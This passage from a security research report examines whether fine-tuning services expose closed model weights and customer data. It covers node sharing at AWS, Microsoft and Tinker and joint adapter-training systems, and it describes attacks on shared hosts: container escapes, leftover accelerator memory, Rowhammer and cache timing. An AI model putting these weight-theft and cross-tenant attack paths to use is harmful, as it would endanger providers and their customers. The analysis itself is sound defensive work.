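Customers can copy a Foundry checkpoint to another resource or subscription, which is useful for a company that trains in one account and runs its products in another. If only the adapter moves, copying does not put OpenAI's base weights anywhere new. It does put the customer's model at risk, because an intruder with sufficient permissions might copy the fine-tuned model into their own subscription and run it there. The intruder would never have the weight files, and the theft would not trigger any cap on outbound data.

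## Dedicated or shared machines: what providers disclose

The fourth premise is that customers share machines, so an attacker could rent capacity on the one running the target's job. This depends on how the provider assigns nodes to jobs. Amazon has published enough about training its Nova models on rented clusters to answer most of the question for those jobs. Microsoft tells Foundry customers where a job may run, but its descriptions of the training tiers don't specify who else uses the machine.

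### Four ways to assign nodes

A *reserved node* runs only one customer's work for the length of a contract, which may last months. A *reassigned node* also runs one customer's work at a time, but the provider gives it to another customer when the job ends. A *divided node* runs jobs for several customers at once. Each customer has a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) or a container (a packaged program that uses the machine's operating system but normally sees only its own files). A *shared program* is a single running program that trains models for several customers, and only its own code keeps their data apart.

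Some cases are borderline under these definitions. Suppose a customer reserves four nodes for a month, one breaks down on the tenth day, and the provider replaces it with a node that someone else was using the day before. According to AWS's *Creating a SageMaker HyperPod cluster*, the service automatically reboots or replaces a node when its monitoring finds a fault. The customer has reserved capacity and not particular machines, so the new node counts as reserved from the moment it arrives. But it carries the main risk of a reassigned node, which is that the previous user may have left something behind.

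A paused job is a borderline case of reassignment. Suppose a provider pauses one customer's job at noon, runs another customer's job on the same node, and resumes the first job at five. If the provider moves the paused job's state to remote storage and clears the node, the two customers have used the node in turn. If the state stays on the node's local disk, the node is divided between them, because it holds both customers' data all afternoon even though only one job is running.

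A company can split a single accelerator among its own research teams. HyperPod, Amazon's cluster service, supports this through an Nvidia feature that cuts one accelerator into partitions with separate memory. Because the teams all belong to one customer, the node is not divided in the sense used here. It would be divided if a provider rented four of its accelerators to one company and four to another, even though no accelerator had two users.

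A node is divided if a service trains two customers' adapters in separate programs, each with its own copy of the base weights. If a single program loads the base weights once and trains both adapters on them, it is a shared program. Thinking Machines' Tinker, for example, runs customers' jobs on shared pools of machines.

Dedicated and shared machines differ in how they keep customers apart. When a customer fine-tunes a closed-weights model, the developer must also keep the weights from that customer. Reserving a node excludes other customers but not the one who ordered the job, so a dedicated machine protects the customer's data more than it protects the developer's weights.

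### Shared networks and storage

Customers with separate nodes may still share the network and the storage system. On a node split between customers, an attacker must break out of a virtual machine or container to read a neighbour's memory. In a shared storage system, the attacker needs only a stolen key or a misconfigured permission, even if the customers use separate nodes. A shared network exposes whatever the nodes send over it unencrypted, including weights if the job uses third-stage sharding.

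A full-parameter checkpoint may also remain in storage long after another customer has taken over the machine that produced it. Nova jobs on HyperPod use a file system that belongs to the customer's group of nodes, and the service copies its contents to the AWS-managed checkpoint bucket. If the customer reduces the group to zero nodes, AWS keeps the file system until the customer removes the group. The files in the bucket remain even after that. AWS advises waiting at least 30 minutes after a job before removing the group, so that the copying can finish.

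### Amazon Nova: whole instances for one customer

On HyperPod, a customer creates a cluster of nodes and manages it with Kubernetes, open-source software that decides which container runs on which machine. To train Nova there, the customer must add a restricted instance group, a set of nodes with extra security limits. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova customization in Amazon SageMaker AI*, from July 2025, calls this group a "specialized isolated environment".

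The nodes in the group are instances, virtual machines that the customer rents from AWS. Nova 2 Lite trains on P5.48xlarge instances, which have eight accelerators each. According to AWS, full-parameter supervised fine-tuning needs at least four of these instances (32 accelerators), and reinforcement fine-tuning on HyperPod needs at least eight (64 accelerators).

In the same list, AWS gives a minimum of four instances but only 16 accelerators for both supervised fine-tuning with an adapter and continued pre-training, even though four instances have 32 accelerators. Either the job leaves half of them idle or one of the numbers is wrong. Adapter training on 16 accelerators is clearly possible, because reinforcement fine-tuning with an adapter, which AWS offers outside HyperPod, needs two instances and 16 accelerators.

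An instance with eight accelerators probably takes up a whole node, leaving no accelerators for another customer's training job. AWS doesn't state in its HyperPod guides that the instance has the physical server to itself. AWS lists settings for a restricted group's instance type and count, storage, network and permissions, but none for requiring a dedicated server.

Whether the nodes are reserved or reassigned depends on what the customer buys. AWS's *Creating a SageMaker HyperPod cluster with Amazon EKS orchestration* lists two options, on-demand capacity and a training plan that reserves machines in advance. An on-demand node presumably returns to a common pool when the customer releases it.

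The fourth premise therefore fails in its original form for Nova on HyperPod, because an attacker cannot rent capacity alongside the target. An attacker could instead rent the target itself, since anyone Amazon accepts as a customer can have Nova's weights loaded onto nodes in their own cluster. In a full-parameter job, those nodes hold the complete training state. The safety of the weights then depends on what Amazon prevents that customer from doing.

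### What a Nova customer can run

Customers have almost full control of the nodes in an ordinary HyperPod cluster. They supply a script that runs on each node during setup. AWS's *Accessing SageMaker HyperPod cluster nodes* explains how to open a command line on a node, and its example ends at a prompt for root, the account with full control of the operating system. Root access is not a problem when customers train an open-weight model, but it would let them copy a closed model's weights out of memory.

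A restricted group lets the customer do much less. The customer starts a job with a command that names a recipe, a file of training settings. In the examples in AWS's *Amazon HyperPod Essential Commands Guide*, the command also names a container from Amazon's registry, and the customer can change settings such as the instance type. The customer doesn't supply a setup script for the nodes.

The nodes also appear to accept only approved containers. AWS's *Troubleshooting the Amazon SageMaker HyperPod observability add-on* says that Amazon's own monitoring tools may fail to start if their containers are not yet on the restricted nodes' allowlist. If Amazon's own tools need approval, an arbitrary customer program is unlikely to be allowed to run.

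Customers cannot serve models from a restricted group, according to AWS's *SageMaker HyperPod cluster metrics*. They can run evaluation jobs, in which a trained or unmodified Nova model answers their test questions and the job writes the answers to their own storage. AWS therefore can't block all data from leaving the cluster for places the customer controls, so it has to control which program produces the output.

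### What a Nova customer can see and reach

Customers see only selected information about the machines. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now provides comprehensive observability for Restricted Instance Groups* (March 2026) announced dashboards that show how busy the accelerators, network and file system are, along with selected logs of training progress, individual steps and errors. Some error reports are Python tracebacks, which list the functions a program was running when it failed. A customer whose job crashes may therefore learn a little about Amazon's training code, but nothing useful about the weights.

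The usual Kubernetes command for reading a container's log doesn't work on restricted nodes because, according to AWS, the communication path it needs is missing. Kubernetes normally uses the same path to open a command line inside a running container, so that probably fails too. Blocking the command line would matter more than blocking the log command, because a command line inside the training container could give access to the weights.

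AWS also isolates restricted nodes from the rest of the customer's cluster. Requests from a program on an ordinary node to the name-lookup service on a restricted node time out. Restricted nodes run their own networking components. According to AWS's *Cluster and task observability*, they cannot use the agent that normally gives containers temporary credentials, so the monitoring software relies on a role attached to the whole group of nodes.

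The customer still chooses that role and the group's subnets and firewall rules. A malicious customer would choose permissive settings, so AWS can't rely on them to keep the weights from leaving. The isolation has to come from controls the customer can't change.

AWS describes the effects of those controls in its guides but says little about how they work. The instructions for opening a root command line contain no exception for restricted nodes. AWS almost certainly blocks root command lines on those nodes, since the container list and the missing log path wouldn't stop someone with root access, but the guides don't confirm this.

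The other question is whether Amazon restricts how the customer, who administers Kubernetes, can start containers. In an ordinary cluster, an administrator can start an approved container with a different command or give it access to the host's files. A list of approved containers prevents neither unless it also restricts how they start. Amazon may well enforce such restrictions, and how well the weights are protected from a hostile customer depends heavily on whether it does.

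The weights at risk of theft may be more valuable than those of the ageing OpenAI models on Microsoft's list. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* describes a subscription that lets organisations train from early checkpoints, saved at different phases of Nova's development, and use new Nova models before general release. HyperPod users of the service must also work in a restricted group. Weights stolen from such a group could include those of a model that Amazon has not yet released widely.

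### Nova training without a cluster

In SageMaker training jobs, the second of Amazon's three platforms for Nova, AWS sets up and manages the machines and runs the job. Reinforcement fine-tuning requires at least two P5.48xlarge instances with an adapter and four with full-parameter training, so each job still gets whole instances. These instances probably serve one customer at a time and go back to the pool afterwards. Unlike on HyperPod, the customer has no Kubernetes cluster to administer, and so has fewer ways to interfere with the training program. Customers can also encrypt the results with their own key, which HyperPod doesn't allow.

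In serverless training, customers can't see even the number of machines used. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (June 2026) introduced a service in which customers pay for the tokens they process and don't set up any infrastructure. The service supports Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models such as gpt-oss-20b. AWS manages the whole process, from generating the model's attempts to saving checkpoints.

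The word "serverless" describes what the customer has to manage, not how AWS assigns nodes to jobs. Amazon could give every job its own nodes and still charge by the token. But it would then pay for accelerators that sit idle while a job waits for the customer's agent to respond, which gives it a financial reason to run several jobs on the same hardware. A customer who rents whole instances pays for that idle time instead.

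Hiding the machines from customers reduces one risk for the developer, because customers have fewer ways to attack the node their own job runs on. But it also leaves the provider free to share nodes between customers, and if the provider does so, a successful attack could also reach other customers' data.

Amazon Bedrock, the third platform, offers the simplest way to customise a Nova model. AWS handles all the infrastructure there too, which is equally consistent with any of the four arrangements.

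### Microsoft Foundry: the region but not the node

Microsoft has three training tiers, and only Standard guarantees that the data will stay in the customer's region. Global copies data and weights to another region but has a lower price and a shorter queue. Developer runs interruptible jobs on idle machines and doesn't guarantee speed or location.

None of this shows whether two customers share a node. A Standard customer knows that the data stays in Sweden, but the node there could be reserved for one customer, reassigned between customers, divided among them or running a program they share. Microsoft warns that a job may have to wait behind others, which suggests a common pool of machines, but Microsoft could assign either whole nodes or parts of nodes from such a pool.

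The Developer tier allows a slightly firmer conclusion. It uses idle capacity, which must belong to machines that do other work when demand is higher, so its nodes are not reserved for the customer. They are at least reassigned between jobs and may be divided among them. Microsoft doesn't say what the other work is. It could be another customer's training or serving. If it is serving, the same node would alternate between the two uses that the main argument compares.

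Location still affects an attacker's chances if nodes are shared. In May 2026, Standard training of GPT-4.1 was available only in North Central US and Sweden Central. GPT-4o and o4-mini could also be trained in East US 2. An attacker who wanted to share a node with a Standard job on one of these models would have at most three regions to try. Global training spreads jobs over more machines, which makes a particular customer harder to find but may also put copies of the weights in more places. It is unclear how many more, because Microsoft may already keep the same base model in those regions for serving.

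Foundry customers also control less of the training job than Nova customers on HyperPod. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply text files and a few settings, but no program for the training host to run. Even on a node divided among customers, a malicious customer would first have to find a flaw in how Microsoft's software handles those files or settings.

Adapters make it practical for fine-tuning jobs to share machines, because the frozen base weights are identical for every customer and a provider can save money by loading them once for several jobs. A provider might still run jobs on separate nodes to simplify security, so the use of adapters is not proof that machines are shared.

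### Arrangements by service

| Service | Method | Arrangement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova on HyperPod | Adapter or full-parameter | Whole instances for one customer; reserved with a training plan, otherwise probably reassigned | AWS |
| Nova in SageMaker training jobs | Adapter or full-parameter | Whole instances for one job, probably reassigned | AWS |
| Nova in serverless training | Multi-turn reinforcement learning | Not disclosed | AWS |
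| Nova on Bedrock | Not researched | Not researched | None |
| Microsoft Foundry | Adapter | Not disclosed in the tier descriptions | Microsoft |
| Tinker | Adapter | Shared pools | Thinking Machines |
| Google's Gemini tuning, OpenAI's own platform, Together AI, Fireworks, Prime Intellect | Not researched | Not researched | None |

The clearest evidence of dedicated machines comes from services that offer full-parameter training, and the only confirmed sharing is at a service that offers only adapters. This fits the memory requirements, since a full-parameter job can fill several nodes by itself. The pattern is reassuring for closed weights, because the jobs that hold the most weights are the least likely to share a machine. However, the evidence comes from three companies, and a provider could still split nodes between full-parameter jobs on small models.

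### Comparing node-hours

Comparing node-hours (nodes multiplied by the hours they run) gives a rough test of the rival view that serving exposes weights more than fine-tuning does. A full-parameter Nova job that runs on four nodes for a hypothetical ten hours uses 40 node-hours. One node that serves a model for 30 days uses 720, or 18 times as many. The job would add more risk than that one node only if a node-hour of training were more than 18 times as risky as a node-hour of serving.

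Amazon's own estimates for its older Nova 1 models are somewhat higher than the invented job. They cover proximal policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that runs several models side by side. Besides the model in training, there is one that scores the answers, one that predicts those scores, and an "anchor", which is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* gives these figures for one run:

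- Nova Micro uses seven instances for 8 hours, or 56 instance-hours.
- Nova Lite uses seven for 16 hours, or 112.
- Nova Pro uses 11 for 26 hours. AWS gives the total as 260, but 11 times 26 is 286.

A single serving node would match the Micro run in just over two days and the Pro run in about twelve. These comparisons favour the rival view, and a popular base model runs on many serving nodes.

Longer or repeated training narrows the gap. The continued pre-training job described earlier, on 10 billion tokens, takes 600 node-hours, equal to running one serving node for 25 days. A customer who ran the 40-node-hour job 18 times to find good settings would use 720 node-hours, as much as the serving node uses in a month.

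Some serving hours also exist only because a customer fine-tuned a model. When AWS launched Nova customisation, customers could run an adapter on demand, but a full-parameter model needed provisioned throughput, serving capacity that the customer books. AWS has since let customers deploy full-parameter Nova models through SageMaker Inference, where they choose the instance type. Either way, a full-parameter model cannot run as a small addition to the base model. If the fine-tuned model runs on its own node for a month, a 40-node-hour fine-tuning job leads to 720 node-hours of serving.

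Node-hours are most useful for estimating the risk from an attacker who is waiting for a weakness to appear on any machine. They understate the risk from an attacker who is also the customer, because a customer can create a restricted group, keep it running for as long as they can pay, and try one method after another on nodes that hold the weights. An ordinary serving interface only lets the same person send prompts and read the answers.

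## Training several customers' adapters on one copy of the base model

A shared program loads the frozen base weights once and trains several customers' adapters on them, so the provider needs less memory. Some serving systems already use one copy of the base weights to answer requests for many adapters. Training is harder because the program must also keep each customer's gradients and optimizer moments separate.

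### One training step with three customers

Suppose three customers send examples for the same step. The first sends two of 500 tokens each, the second sends four of 250, and the third sends one of 2,000. The program joins them into one batch of 4,000 tokens and then works through five stages:

1. At each layer, it multiplies the vectors of all 4,000 tokens by the base weight matrix *W* in one operation.
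2. It picks out each customer's tokens, passes them through that customer's adapter and adds the result. For a token vector *x* from customer *i*, the layer's output is *Wx* + (*α*/*r*) × *B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ*x*.
3. After the last layer, it computes a separate loss for each customer.
4. In the backward pass, the error signals of all the tokens go through *W* together, but the program computes each adapter's gradient only from its own customer's tokens.
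5. The optimizer updates each adapter using that customer's moments and learning rate.

In principle, the jobs don't affect each other. If the program adds up three customers' losses, *L* = *L*₁ + *L*₂ + *L*₃, the gradient of *L* with respect to the first customer's adapter equals the gradient of *L*₁, because that adapter doesn't affect the other two losses. *tLoRA* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for training adapters jointly, therefore describes training the combined model as functionally equivalent to training each adapter separately.

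The customers share:

- the base weights
- the program and all its permissions
- the accelerators' memory
- the batch that passes through each layer

Each customer expects privacy for:

- their adapter, its gradients and its moments
- their examples and the activations computed from them
- the loss values and generated text that the program returns
- their checkpoints

Only the program's own bookkeeping keeps the items in the second list private. An accelerator can stop one program from reading another's memory, but here all the data belong to the same program.

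Some programs mix the customers' data more than the five stages suggest. According to Zuo and colleagues, an earlier system named LoRAFusion runs every job's tokens through every job's adapter, although only the results from a job's own adapter are useful. With three jobs of equal size, two thirds of that work is wasted. Their own system, ALTO, runs each job's tokens through only that job's adapter. This is faster, and probably also safer, because the program never combines one job's tokens with another job's adapter.

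### Why sharing pays off with small batches

Much of the time a training step takes doesn't depend on the size of the batch. At every step, the accelerators have to read the base weights and, if the model is sharded, send its layers to each other. Suppose, for illustration, that this takes one second per step and each example adds a tenth of a second. Ten customers with two examples each would need 12 seconds if they took turns, but 3 seconds if they shared a step.

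A customer training alone could spread the fixed overhead over a larger batch, but adapters often learn less well from large batches. In Zuo and colleagues' tests on two models, quality was best with batches of up to 16 examples and got worse above 32. Small batches also work poorly with ordinary sharding, which gives each accelerator different examples. A job with one example per step on four accelerators leaves three with nothing to train on, though they must still exchange the base weights. ALTO gives each accelerator a different adapter, so all four can train.

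The same team measured the benefit by training 32 adapters on a 1-billion-parameter model. With one example per adapter in each step, joint training was 5.1 times as fast as training the adapters one after another (395 seconds compared with 2,017). With four examples per adapter, it was 2.5 times as fast.

### Tinker's worker pools

In its launch announcement for Tinker, Thinking Machines said it uses LoRA so that several training runs can share the same pool of compute, which lowers costs. Sharing one copy of the base model saves the most memory when the model is very large. At 16 bits per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2,000 GB, so each separate copy would need at least four nodes with 640 GB of memory each.

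*Under the Hood*, part of Thinking Machines' documentation, describes how Tinker trains several customers' adapters on one copy of the base model. When a customer starts a job, Tinker assigns it to a worker pool, a group of machines that repeat the same operations in lock-step. Each repetition, called a "clock cycle", includes a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update. One cycle may train several adapters, "often from different users".

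The customer's program runs elsewhere and controls the training through calls to Tinker. It sends a batch with `forward_backward`, which computes the gradients, and then calls `optim_step` to update the adapter. It can also call `sample` to generate text with the model. While one customer's program prepares its next batch or scores answers, the pool can work for other customers.

Because the machines work in lock-step, a customer with two examples has to wait until the pool has finished everyone else's. A small batch therefore takes as long as a large one, although the customer pays only for the computation used. A program that waits for the gradients before requesting the update uses three cycles per training step, while one that sends both requests at once uses one. If a cycle took ten seconds (again an invented figure), a job of 500 steps would take about 83 minutes with one cycle per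 step and more than four hours with three, and the customer's adapter would stay in the pool throughout.

These calls give customers more control than Microsoft's service does. A Tinker customer decides what goes into every step and names a loss function for it. RAND warns that weights are easy to extract when customers can freely choose the loss function. That warning applies to these calls, so a provider that offered them for a closed model would have to restrict the loss functions customers can use and the results it returns.

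Tinker has largely avoided that problem because nearly all its models have open weights. When the service became generally available in December 2025, it added Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In July 2026 the company released its first model, which has 975 billion parameters. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) announced that the full weights were available, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) confirmed that anyone could download them from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

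There has been at least one exception. On 6 November 2026 the company released Inkling 2 Small, a 594-billion-parameter model that developers could fine-tune on Tinker, but it did not plan to publish the weights until the following week, according to *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. For at least a few days, customers could train on a model whose weights were still secret. If Tinker ran those jobs in its usual pools, theft of the base weights was briefly a concern there too.

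### Four research systems and their gains

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *LobRA* that simply merging several customers' jobs used more accelerator time than running them one after another, because the examples varied in length. Long examples need more memory, so the provider has to spread each copy of the model over more accelerators, and the extra communication also slows down the short examples. LobRA keeps copies spread over different numbers of accelerators and sends most short examples to the copies that use fewer.

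Li and colleagues address the related problem of choosing which jobs to combine. In one of their tests, merging two jobs raised total throughput by 29%, but another pair ran more slowly together than separately. tLoRA therefore looks for jobs with complementary needs, and mostly combines small jobs with large ones.

ALTO gives each fine-tuning task its own copy of the base model and shares that copy among the task's many trial runs with different settings. Tasks from different users share the cluster, but each runs in its own program. Customers fine-tuning a closed-weight model may need dozens of runs to find good settings, so the provider could get much of the saving by merging each customer's own runs, without putting two customers in the same program.

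In reinforcement learning, generating and scoring the model's answers takes 10 to 100 times as long as the updates. *MARLAAS* (Yu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a system built at Huawei, therefore generates answers for many customers in joint batches but updates only one adapter at a time. Between these phases, a central manager stores every customer's adapter, optimizer state and generated answers.

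| System | What the jobs share | Test set-up | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LobRA, Lin and colleagues | Several copies of the base model, with batches merged across jobs | 6 jobs on 16 accelerators; 12 jobs on 64 | 45–61% less accelerator time than simple merging |
| tLoRA, Li and colleagues | One combined model for each group of jobs | 12 accelerators, and a simulated cluster of 128 | 1.2–1.8 times the throughput |
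| ALTO, Zuo and colleagues | One copy of the base model for all trial runs of a task | 60 or 64 runs on one to four accelerators; 11 tasks on eight | Up to 13.8 times as fast as LoRAFusion |
| MARLaaS, Yu and colleagues | Text generation, but not updates | Up to 32 jobs on one or two nodes with 16 accelerators each | Up to 4.3 times the utilization and 85% less time |

Part of ALTO's speedup comes from stopping weak runs early, which cut the number of training examples used by 72 to 83%. MARLaaS raised accelerator utilization from a very low starting point, and utilization was still below 10% in its main comparison. LobRA's gain is smaller when the baseline has the same improvements. In that comparison, it was 1.32 to 1.44 times as fast as running the jobs one at a time.

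None of the four papers appears to test isolation between tenants. Their experiments measure speed, utilization and in some cases the quality of the trained models. Good quality is weak evidence that examples reach the right adapter, because a model trained on someone else's data would probably do badly. But tLoRA's jobs all use the same mathematics dataset by default, the trial runs in an ALTO task share a dataset, and MARLaaS's main comparison trains ten copies of the same search task. In these tests, sometimes sending examples to the wrong adapter would barely change the scores. LobRA's tests use different datasets but measure accelerator time.

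The same gap exists in agentscope-ai's *TuFT*, an open-source server that accepts the same calls as Tinker and trains several users' adapters on each base model. Its guide explains how to run the project's tests but describes no tests of isolation between users.

### The trade-off for closed weights

Lin and colleagues list closed models among the uses for joint training, but no provider described so far has said that it trains closed models this way. Suppose 20 customers each want to train a rank-16 adapter on a closed model with 70 billion parameters, and each job takes two hours on its own node. The provider can run the jobs on 20 nodes at once or combine them on one. The combined job needs 140 GB for the base weights and about 66 GB for the 20 adapters and their training state, which leaves over 400 GB of a 640 GB node for activations. If sharing makes training 1.6 times as efficient,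 which is within tLoRA's range, the single node finishes the 40 hours of training in 25 hours.

| | 20 separate nodes | One shared pool |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the base weights | 20 | 1 |
| Customers per copy | 1 | 20 |
| Hours that each copy stays loaded | 2 | 25 |
| Total node-hours | 40 | 25 |
| Base weights read from storage | 2,800 GB | 140 GB |
| Other customers exposed if one job's user breaks in | None | Up to 19 |

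Sharing helps against an outsider who is waiting for a weakness to appear on any node, because the weights are in memory for 25 node-hours instead of 40. The provider also moves them across the network once instead of 20 times, and has only one node to watch.

Sharing changes the developer's risk from a malicious customer less than the table might suggest. Suppose each customer has a one in 1,000 chance of being an attacker who takes control of the training program. The chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, in both arrangements, and either way the attacker finds a complete copy of the base weights. Sharing does put the other customers at risk. An attacker on a separate node gets nothing of theirs, but in the pool the other 19 adapters are in the same program, along with any examples it is processing.

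This calculation assumes that an attack is equally likely to succeed in both cases. It may be more likely in a pool, because an intruder has 25 hours to work instead of two. Lin and colleagues cite about 8.5 new fine-tuning jobs per hour. At two hours per job, about 17 would be running at any time, so a real pool might never empty, which would keep the base weights loaded around the clock, as they are on a serving node. The provider could limit this risk by regularly restarting the pool from a clean system. LobRA already saves the adapters and restarts when its set of jobs requires a new layout, which takes less than three minutes and doesn't require saving the base model. Reinstalling the node's software would take longer, but the provider could do it at the same time.

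Sharing does not always mean fewer copies of the base model. LobRA trained 12 jobs on seven copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, but used eight copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for six jobs. A provider chooses the number of copies partly for speed, so it may use the savings from sharing to finish jobs sooner instead of reducing the number of hosts that hold the weights.

### Misrouted examples and adapters

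Researchers have demonstrated leaks between customers in shared serving systems. There appears to be no published attack on shared adapter training, so the claims about training below are conjecture based on how the systems work.

The most serious failure would be mixing up two customers' data. tLoRA gathers each adapter's tokens, multiplies them by that adapter's matrices and puts the results back in their original places. If the list matching tokens to adapters were wrong, one customer's adapter would learn from another's examples. The customer who received that adapter could then test whether a particular record was in the training data, or perhaps get the model to repeat parts of it.

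A mix-up could also occur when one job replaces another. If the program didn't clear the old adapter and its optimizer moments, the new customer's job would start from the previous customer's model. A simpler mistake would be to send a customer the wrong checkpoint, which would give them another customer's complete adapter.

Packing is another possible source of error. To avoid wasting computation, some training programs join short examples into one long sequence and use a mask to stop tokens in one example from drawing on the others. If a program packed two customers' examples together and got the mask wrong, one customer's text would influence the other's results. Lin and colleagues pad short examples with blank tokens instead, but say their design would also work with packing.

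A provider could look for such errors by training a job once alone and once alongside other jobs that use different data, then comparing the two resulting adapters. This would catch errors that occur every time, but it could miss one that occurs only when two jobs start or stop at the same moment.

### Timing

The demonstrated leaks in serving come mainly from caches. A server can store the intermediate results from processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse them for later prompts that begin the same way. This speeds up the later responses, so an attacker can guess the beginning of someone else's prompt and check the guess by measuring the delay. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) used such delays to recover prompts on local systems and found that popular services, including Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI, shared caches of a kind that could leak. *Mirage* (2026) describes several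 related attacks and notes that a separate cache for each user removes the leak but prevents reuse between users.

This attack has no obvious counterpart in adapter training. Each forward pass has to compute new results because the adapter changes after every step. Text generation during reinforcement learning uses a cache, but different adapters generally produce different intermediate results for the same text, so a correct program can't reuse one customer's results for another.

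Timing could still reveal how much work the other customers are doing. Thinking Machines say that Tinker's response time depends on overall load, so a customer who sent identical batches and timed the replies might notice when a large job started or ended. Yu and colleagues measured how much jobs can delay each other in a system that makes them wait for one another, though they treated this as an efficiency problem. One job generated its answers in 23 seconds and then waited another 60.

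That reveals the size of a neighbour's job but not its content. In a pool with many customers, it would be hard to tell which customer caused a delay. Heavy load also hides the demonstrated cache leaks. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the difference in response time between cached and uncached prompts disappeared as load increased, because queueing and batching accounted for most of the delay.

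### Numerical effects of batching

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In bf16, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. An accelerator may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, so a customer's results could vary slightly with the number of examples other customers send. The customer might be able to tell from this that the batch had changed size, but seems unlikely to learn any of the other customers' text.

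Some mixture-of-experts models could pass a stronger signal from one customer to another. If each expert block accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch, many tokens from one customer could crowd out another's and visibly change the second customer's output. A provider can avoid this by setting no limit or by giving each customer a separate one.

Numerical errors could also spread between jobs. *GEPARD* (2026), a report on a speech model, describes an adapter run that failed after 135,000 steps because a batch contained no valid labels for one of the model's outputs. The program divided zero by zero, and the undefined result ruined the model in a single step. Only one job was running, so this doesn't show that such an error can spread between customers, and it shouldn't if the program keeps their losses and gradients separate. But many training programs limit the size of updates by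 measuring the overall size of the gradients and scaling them all down together. If a shared program did this across all its adapters, one undefined value would ruin every customer's update. An attacker could use this to sabotage other jobs, though not to steal from them.

### Sharing trained parameters as well

All these leaks would require an error or a side effect, because the customers share only frozen parameters. Some systems save more memory by giving many adapters a common trained part. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) criticises designs that keep updating this common part with new users' data, because one customer's examples then change parameters that other customers use, even when the software works as intended. The paper's method trains the common part only on public data that the provider owns, and uses each customer's private data only to train a separate part of the adapter.

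## Attacks that cross between customers on shared hosts, and the defences

An error in a shared training program could mix customers' data. An attacker can also bypass the program by taking control of the machine it runs on, reading its memory, or obtaining cloud permissions that give access to its files.

### Escaping from a container

Containers share the host's operating system, so an attacker who escapes one and becomes root on the host can read every other container's files and memory, including any weights.

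Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, reported such an escape to Nvidia in May 2025 at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to a host's accelerators. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a setup program on the host with root privileges. That program accepted settings from the container's image, the packaged files from which a container starts. A customer who supplied a malicious image could therefore run code as root on the host. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

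Wiz proved the escape by writing a file as root on a test host and took no weights. Nvidia announced the flaw on 15 July 2025 and fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. As of 18 July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no known exploitation, according to MITRE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-23266*.

Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit in 2024. It also says that similar escapes gave it access to sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, which run AI models for customers. Those cases are better evidence that the boundary fails in practice, because they happened on live services.

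The flaw mainly threatens shared nodes where only containers separate the customers. Wiz advises providers to assume that containers will fail and to add a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine for each customer. Gaining root inside a virtual machine does not give an attacker control of the host.

A reserved or reassigned node has no other customer to attack, but the customer who ordered the job may be the attacker. In a Nova job on HyperPod, a container escape could give that customer root access to a node that holds Amazon's closed weights in memory. This flaw probably could not be exploited there, because the attacker has to supply the container image and the restricted nodes appear to accept only approved images.

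### Data left in accelerator memory

Accelerators have a small, fast local memory that holds the numbers a program is currently using. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that some accelerators from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination let one program read what another had left in this memory, even if the two ran in separate containers. Trail of Bits used this leftover data to reconstruct a chatbot's replies to another user.

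SecurityWeek reported that the attacker's program had to be on the same machine and listening while the victim's program ran. According to SC Media, one large AMD card leaked about 5.5 MB each time a small program ran on it, or about 181 MB per chatbot query. TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs* mentions an error in the reconstructed text, where the listener recovered the word "Facebook" although the model had named a different company.

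Local memory also holds pieces of the weights, because every multiplication needs them. The 181 MB leaked per query is about 1% of the size of an 8-billion-parameter model stored in 16 bits. In an adapter job the base weights stay the same at every step, so a listener might collect more of them over time, but would then have to work out where each piece belonged. Trail of Bits demonstrated only the theft of text, so stealing weights this way is conjecture.

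The manufacturers issued updates to remedy the flaw. Programmers can also make each program clear its local memory when it finishes, though TechRepublic reports that this is difficult to do and to verify. Amazon uses P5 instances for Nova, and their accelerators are made by Nvidia, which Trail of Bits did not list among the affected manufacturers.

LeftoverLocals threatens divided nodes where customers share an accelerator. On a reassigned node, the next customer arrives after the job has ended, so the main concern is the accelerator's much larger main memory. In the 70-billion-parameter example, each accelerator held 52.5 GB of training state. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) saw signs that Nvidia's software clears this memory. After a victim's program had run on one card, they found about 100 blocks filled with zeros. A provider can also reset the accelerators between customers.

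### Memory errors that open up other programs' memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a row of cells. If a program accesses one row very often, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and change their bits. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program alter data it has no permission to access.

Security researchers have used Rowhammer against ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to demonstrate the attack on Nvidia accelerators, using cards with GDDR6 memory. The attack changed bits in a model's weights, which reduced the model's accuracy by up to 80% but did not give the attacker a copy of the model.

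The GPUBreach attack used the same effect to steal data. An accelerator stores page tables, which record which memory each program may use, in the same memory as the programs' data. Lin and colleagues changed a bit in the attacking program's page table so that the program could edit its own permissions. It could then read and write all of the accelerator's memory.

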